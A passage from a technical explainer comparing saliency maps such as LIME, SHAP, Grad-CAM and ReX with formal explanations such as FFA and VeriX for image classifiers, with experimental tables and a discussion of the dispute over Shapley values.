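| LIME-style linear fit | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0 |
| SHAP | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0 |
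| FFA | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The gradient methods need a smooth score, so the first two rows use p1 × (p2 + p3p4 − p2p3p4), which is 1 for every "yes" and 0 for every "no". The LIME-style fit treats each pixel as a segment and weights all 32 rows equally, whereas LIME itself gives more weight to rows that resemble the original. Grad-CAM is missing because the example has no convolutional layer.

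The gradient doesn't distinguish p2, p3 and p4 from the useless p5, because no small change to any one of them lowers the score while the others are white. VeriX's one-pixel sensitivity order doesn't distinguish them either. The other three saliency methods rank the pixels in the same order. Integrated gradients reproduces the Shapley values computed earlier from sufficient sets, and the linear fit reproduces the Banzhaf values. The values match here because black is the worst value for every free pixel, and they stop matching in classifiers where a black pixel can help.

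FFA measures how often a pixel appears in AXps, which are minimal sets of pixels that guarantee the classifier's prediction. A set either guarantees the prediction or doesn't, so a pixel can change the classifier's score a lot without being in any AXp, or be in many AXps while barely changing the score.

### The 2023 image experiment

Yu and colleagues measured how far LIME and SHAP are from FFA. Their classifiers were boosted trees, not neural networks, with 25 trees of depth 3 per class. The tasks were to tell a handwritten 1 from a 3, a 1 from a 7, and a normal chest X-ray from one showing pneumonia. The models classified 99% of the test digits and 83% of the test X-rays correctly. The team explained 15 test images per task.

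The program could list every AXp for images of 10 × 10 pixels, so the reference is the exact FFA. Yu's team took the absolute values of the LIME and SHAP scores and rescaled them to the range 0 to 1. The error is the sum of the differences from FFA over all 100 pixels. Kendall's tau compares two rankings and runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Rank-biased overlap (RBO) runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top places.

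| Task, 10 × 10 | Measure | LIME | SHAP | FFA, 10 s | FFA, 2 min | FFA, 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | error | 11.50 | 10.07 | 5.74 | 4.62 | 2.67 |
| | tau | −0.15 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| | RBO | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 1 or 7 | error | 12.64 | 8.28 | 4.16 | 2.50 | 1.01 |
| | tau | −0.33 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| | RBO | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
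| X-rays | error | 17.32 | 17.90 | 5.37 | 3.39 | 1.64 |
| | tau | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| | RBO | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

LIME and SHAP each took less than a second per image. After ten seconds, the FFA estimate was closer to the exact FFA than either on every measure, though SHAP's tau for the 1-or-3 task was nearly the same.

At the full 28 × 28 pixels, a complete list was out of reach, and the reference is the FFA estimate after two hours.

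| Task, 28 × 28 | Measure | LIME | SHAP | FFA, 10 s | FFA, 2 min | FFA, 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | error | 49.66 | 22.77 | 9.44 | 6.81 | 2.69 |
| | tau | −0.80 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 1 or 7 | error | 55.10 | 24.92 | 11.78 | 6.94 | 2.18 |
| | tau | −0.79 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| X-rays | error | 62.94 | 31.55 | 8.17 | 5.69 | 3.10 |
| | tau | −0.66 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

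#### What the comparison can prove

The experiment judges attributions by how close they are to FFA. An FFA estimate gets closer as the program runs, while SHAP was not designed to approximate FFA. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion holds "if we agree that FFA is a correct measure of feature attribution".

Other formal scores would fail the same test. On the five-pixel row, SHAP has an error of 0.91 after each score is divided by the highest one. The Shapley value based on sufficient sets, which is as rigorous as FFA, has an error of 0.79. Much of the measured error may therefore come from a difference in definition.

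Dropping the signs also distorts SHAP maps. Suppose a classifier returns "yes" when pixel *q* is black or when pixels *a*, *b* and *c* are all white, and the image is all white. The only AXp is {*a*, *b*, *c*}, so *q* is irrelevant. SHAP gives 0.23 to each of *a*, *b* and *c* and −0.27 to *q*, so taking absolute values makes *q* the brightest pixel on the map. If the negative score were set to 0 instead, the rescaled SHAP map would match FFA exactly.

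The 28 × 28 results are weaker evidence than the 10 × 10 ones because the reference is unfinished. The shorter estimates presumably come from the start of the same two-hour run. If so, every AXp they count is also in the reference, and an early bias in the search would affect both without showing up as error.

LIME's tau of about −0.80 is strange because it means LIME ranked the pixels almost backwards, while a random ranking should score near 0. One possible cause is the large number of unused pixels. A tree of depth 3 has at most seven splits, so 25 trees for each of two classes can use at most 350 of the 784 pixels, and the other 434 or more all have an FFA of exactly 0. The result may depend on how LIME scores these pixels and how the comparison breaks ties, so it shouldn't count as a general finding about LIME.

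The experiment could not include gradients, integrated gradients or Grad-CAM, because a boosted tree's output changes in steps and its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. The results support only the narrower conclusion that LIME and SHAP are poor substitutes for FFA on these models when the reader wants FFA.

### VeriX against Anchors and LIME

Wu and colleagues compared single explanations on neural networks. One method they compared against, Anchors, divides the image into segments and selects those that almost always keep the class the same. The table gives averages per image and repeats VeriX's earlier results for comparison.

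| Method | MNIST size | MNIST time | Traffic-sign size | Traffic-sign time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 181 pixels | 175 s | 357 pixels | 854 s |
| Anchors | 495 pixels | 13 s | 558 pixels | 26 s |
| LIME | 433 pixels | 9 s | 453 pixels | 8 s |

VeriX's explanations are much smaller on MNIST and moderately smaller on the signs, but they take between 13 and 109 times as long to compute. Part of the size difference arises because Anchors and LIME have to include or leave out whole segments, and a bad segmentation can spoil the result. For example, in one photograph of a "keep right" sign with strong light behind it, part of the anchor lies outside the sign.

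To test robustness, Wu's team took 100 Anchors explanations from each dataset and pasted each one onto other images from the same dataset. An explanation passed only if the predicted class never changed.

| Images per explanation | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST explanations that passed | 85% | 52% | 40% | 37% |
| Traffic-sign explanations that passed | 72% | 23% | 16% | 15% |

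The paper lists VeriX at 100%, but that figure comes from the proof and covers only changes within epsilon. Pasting a mask onto another image changes the free pixels far more than that, so a VeriX mask might also fail the test. The test is also strict. An anchor that keeps the class on 99% of images has only a 37% chance of keeping it in all of 100 independent tries, so the 52% on MNIST suggests that many anchors are very reliable. Anchors are meant to keep the class "almost always", and on MNIST they roughly do. The method can't rule out exceptions, and in one of them the classification changed from "keep right" to "yield" with 99.92% confidence.

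LIME has no robustness figures because, as the paper says, robustness isn't its main goal.

### The dispute over SHAP

SHAP software usually estimates its scores, so sampling error could explain some of the disagreement with formal explanations. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that the exact scores are misleading too. It shows that an irrelevant feature, meaning one in no AXp, can have a non-zero score and can outrank a relevant feature. It also shows that a relevant feature can score 0, even when an irrelevant one in the same prediction does not.

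Pixel *q* above is an example of the misranking. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives another, a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist among Boolean functions with arbitrarily many variables, not just in small examples.

A relevant pixel scores 0 when its effects cancel out. Suppose pixel *s* selects which of two other pixels, *a* or *b*, the classifier uses. The answer is "yes" if *s* and *a* are white, or if *s* is black and *b* is white. The all-white image has the AXps {*s*, *a*} and {*a*, *b*}. If *a* is already held, holding *s* raises the average output from 0.75 to 1. If *b* is already held, holding *s* lowers it from 0.75 to 0.5. These two effects have equal weight, and holding *s* doesn't change the average in the remaining cases.

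| Score | *s* | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| FFA | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Shapley value from sufficient sets | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

A SHAP map would show *s* as blank, although *s* decides which of the other pixels counts.

#### The defence and the reply

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the objection that SHAP and relevance measure different things. It argues that it is hard to see what meaning the scores could have that would not mislead a decision-maker. It also quotes the common claim that Shapley values in explainability give a score of 0 to a feature with no influence on the prediction.

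Whether SHAP breaks that promise depends on what "influence" means. SHAP gives 0 to a pixel that never affects the output for any image, such as p5, but pixel *q* does affect the output for other images. Before any pixel is known, the chance of a "yes" is 56%, and learning that *q* is white cuts it to 13%. The negative score correctly reflects that drop, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which pixels guarantee this "yes", because *q* is in no AXp and no CXp.

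*Explainability is NOT a Game* considers whether the sign could solve the problem and concludes that it can't, because the irrelevant feature in its example plays no part in either setting or changing the prediction. That is true of minimal explanations for the given image, but SHAP also averages over other images. *Null importance* (2026) points out more generally that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the quantity whose Shapley value is computed, and that contributions can cancel.

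The defence therefore works for a signed map labelled as an average effect on the output, but not for an unsigned map whose reader assumes the bright pixels are the ones the prediction needs. In an income example from Yu and colleagues, both AXps contain the person's education. Neither LIME nor SHAP ranks education first, and both give weight to family relationship, which is irrelevant. It is not known how often image classifiers produce serious misrankings. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the question of which functions are affected to later research.

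#### Repairing the score

*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the faults solely to the choice of *u*(*S*), the value given to each set of pixels, and not to Shapley values themselves. If *u*(*S*) is 1 for a sufficient set and 0 otherwise, *q* scores 0 and each of its three companions scores 1/3, while the selector *s* gets the positive score in the table. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) develops corrected scores of this kind and proposes simple changes to the SHAP tool. Létoffé and colleagues still warn that the usual non-symbolic methods can mislead people in high-stakes decisions.

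Exact FFA is slow to compute because it is hard to decide whether a pixel is relevant. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about scoring facts in databases, points out that the same difficulty affects any score that is zero for the irrelevant pixels and only those. SHAP is often faster partly because it doesn't have to decide relevance.

### Other tests of saliency maps

A saliency map can look convincing without depending much on the model. Adebayo and colleagues introduced a check for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer, and recomputed the maps. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, produced nearly the same maps from a network that had lost most of what it had learned. Its maps seem to show mostly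 the image's edges.

An exact formal map depends only on the classifier's answers within the allowed changes to the image. If randomising the classifier's weights changes the AXps, the list of AXps behind the map changes too. This randomisation test is less useful for formal maps than for saliency maps because it can't detect a partial list or a badly chosen epsilon.

Comparisons between saliency methods often use deletion, which blacks out an image's pixels, starting with those brightest on the map, and records how quickly the network's confidence falls. A faster fall gives a lower score, which counts as better. Two recent evaluations used deletion on a ResNet50 with ImageNet photographs and ranked the same two methods in opposite orders. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14.7 for Grad-CAM and 18.5 for integrated gradients, while *Causal Explanations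 for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.41 for Grad-CAM and 0.18 for integrated gradients. Their procedures differ in details such as scaling by the network's original confidence, and such details can evidently reverse a ranking.

Chockler's team also argues that deletion is a poor measure when an image contains several explanations. In their photograph of a starfish, each of four separate regions is enough on its own to produce the classification. An accurate map marks all four, and the classifier's confidence stays high until deletion has damaged all of them. A map that marks one region and scatters the rest of its marks at random can score better. The same problem would arise for an FFA map of an image with many interchangeable AXps.

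Elisha and colleagues argue that most evaluations test only one kind of question. "Why a sports car?" may need a different map from "Why a sports car and not a convertible?" or "Why a car at all?" They designed four measures for such questions and compared ten combinations of method and network family on three datasets. Iterated integrated attributions, which extends integrated gradients to the inner layers of the network, ranked first on these measures in every comparison. Some of the researchers also invented that method, so an independent replication would be useful.

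The race-based model that Biradar and colleagues tested comes from the kind of attack on LIME and SHAP described earlier. Scores based on AXps are harder to manipulate this way because they are computed from the model's logic rather than from altered samples.

#### Do people benefit?

Saliency maps have done poorly in user studies. People in the colour-scale study described earlier barely beat guessing when they judged predictions. Kim, Meister and colleagues tested several kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM, in *HIVE* (2022). They found that the explanations made people trust predictions, including wrong ones, and didn't help them enough to tell right predictions from wrong.

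Formal maps have no comparable evidence in their favour. Yu's and Wu's teams evaluated their maps computationally, without human participants. A proof guarantees that a map is correct, but people may still misread it, and a scattered formal map could easily be harder to use than a smooth Grad-CAM one. A fair study would ask people a question they can answer from the map, such as whether the class could change if a marked region stayed the same.

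### Two approaches in between

#### Causal explanations

Causal explanations are also minimal sufficient sets, but they need to be sufficient only on a single masked image. Chockler and colleagues define a causal explanation as a minimal set of pixels that produces the original class when every other pixel is set to a fixed masking value, such as black.

Their tool, ReX, needs only the classifier's answers:

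1. ReX divides the image into four random rectangles and tries the combinations of showing and hiding them.
2. It scores each rectangle by how few others have to be visible with it to keep the class.
3. It splits the high-scoring rectangles into four again and repeats the test, until the pieces have fewer than ten pixels or all score the same.
4. It repeats the whole process from 20 random starting divisions and averages the scores into a heat map.
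5. It then shows pixels in order of score, starting with the highest, until the original class returns.

The heat map approximates a masking version of the responsibility index. The set from the last step may contain a few superfluous pixels.

The team compared ReX with saliency methods by applying the last step to every method's map. The table shows how much of the image each method needed, on average, for ImageNet photographs. ViT is a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network.

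| Method | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 38.7% | 13.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% |

ReX had the smallest sets for all three networks. Again, the measure favours the method it was built around, since ReX aims to find small sufficient sets. A second measure, insertion, uncovers pixels in order of importance and gives a higher score when confidence rises quickly. The paper says that ReX outperforms the other tools on insertion, but its tables show LIME ahead on all four datasets with the ViT.

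The weaker test of sufficiency can give very different results from a formal one. In the selector example, with black as the masking value, showing only pixel *b* gives "yes", because *s* is then black and the classifier uses *b*. Restoring *s* to its original value as well changes the answer to "no", because the classifier then uses *a*, which is still masked.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* shows a small set of pixels that a ResNet50 classifies as a ladybug. Adding a few more pixels from the photograph changes the classification to newt (the paper gives the number as 10 in one passage and 20 in another). Adding pixels to a formal sufficient set can never change the classification. The paper proves that causal and abductive explanations are equivalent when the test covers all possible images, but its experiments set the masked pixels to zero.

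The paper also calls a set of pixels necessary if masking it changes the class. Such a set resembles a CXp, except that the pixels undergo one fixed change, whereas a CXp considers any allowed change. Pixels in a necessary set don't have to be in every AXp. A set that is both sufficient and necessary is called "complete". Recovering the class took about 4% of the image on average, while matching the original confidence almost exactly took about 53%. A small causal explanation may therefore leave out much of what determines the network's confidence.

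#### EXP-CAM

*EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) trains a small network for each image to draw the mask. The training rewards masks that preserve the class, the output probabilities and the activity inside the classifier, and penalises masks that are large, blurred or scattered. It also fills the hidden area with random noise and penalises any change of class, which imitates the guarantee of an AXp, but only for the noise samples tried.

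For a three-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, abductive explanations typically covered large connected regions of the digit, whereas EXP-CAM's masks kept about 1–2% of the pixels, or 8 to 16 of the 784. The network still returned the same class with similar confidence when given these masks.

The abductive explanations aren't wasteful, because they have to withstand every allowed change to the hidden pixels, whereas EXP-CAM's masks only have to withstand a sample of noise. Relaxing the guarantee also shortened the 99% explanations described earlier. Suhail and colleagues leave formal guarantees of minimality to future work.

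EXP-CAM's masks also depend on hand-set weights, so their size depends as much on the settings as on the classifier. The penalty on mask size ranges from 5.3 to 80 across the photographs in the comparison with Grad-CAM. A high penalty can reduce an image of an otter to 2% of its pixels, while omitting the penalty can produce an outline of the whole object. The masks are useful for spotting odd behaviour, such as a toilet seat classified as a paint brush because of the print on it.

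### The strongest case for saliency maps

Saliency methods work on networks that formal methods can't yet handle. Chockler and colleagues ran them on ConvNeXt-Large with full-size photographs. Grad-CAM took almost no longer than a single prediction, the other gradient methods took about 3 seconds per map, and ReX and LIME took about 4 seconds. FaVeX needed 109 minutes per image to produce a single mask on a much smaller network. At these speeds, 1,000 images would take about an hour with ReX or LIME and 76 days with FaVeX, so someone looking for a pattern across a whole dataset has little choice but to use saliency methods.

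Saliency maps are also fast enough to compute and compare across many images, which can reveal patterns that a single formal map can't. If hundreds of Grad-CAM maps highlight the same background corner, that is a good reason to investigate, even if each map is rough.

Signed scores, such as SHAP's, can show that one area supports the class and another counts against it. FFA has no negative values, so an FFA map can't show this difference. In the example with pixel *q*, FFA gives *q* a score of 0 even though *q* made a "yes" much less likely.

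Saliency scores can also reflect partial evidence. In the five-pixel example, holding p1 white doubles the share of images that get a "yes", from 5/16 to 5/8, but holding p1 still fails a test of sufficiency, just as holding p5 does. The AxFi score described earlier recovers some of this partial evidence, but computing it requires the full list of CXps.

### Which map suits which purpose

The choice between these maps and saliency maps depends first on whether the reader needs a guarantee. If so, either the network must be small enough or the units coarse enough for a verifier to handle.

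| Purpose | Suitable map | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that some pixels fix the class | VeriX or FaVeX mask | holds only within epsilon |
| See how widely sufficient sets rely on each pixel | FFA, from a complete list if possible | can hide a pixel that is enough by itself |
| Find pixels that can change the class alone | one verifier query per pixel | many images have none |
| Screen thousands of images from a large network | Grad-CAM | coarse, and weak on some transformers |
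| Find a small region that the network recognises | ReX | depends on the masking value |
| Show evidence for and against a class | SHAP with its signs | a zero doesn't prove irrelevance |
| Ask why one class and not another | a CXp aimed at that class, or a contrastive saliency map | only the CXp comes with a proof |

For a large network, the two kinds of map work best in sequence. Grad-CAM or ReX can find a suspicious region, such as a watermark or a patch of background. A verifier can then treat that region as a single patch and determine whether changing it within epsilon can change the class. If the network is too large for the verifier, altering the region in many images also tests the suspicion directly, but gives weaker evidence.
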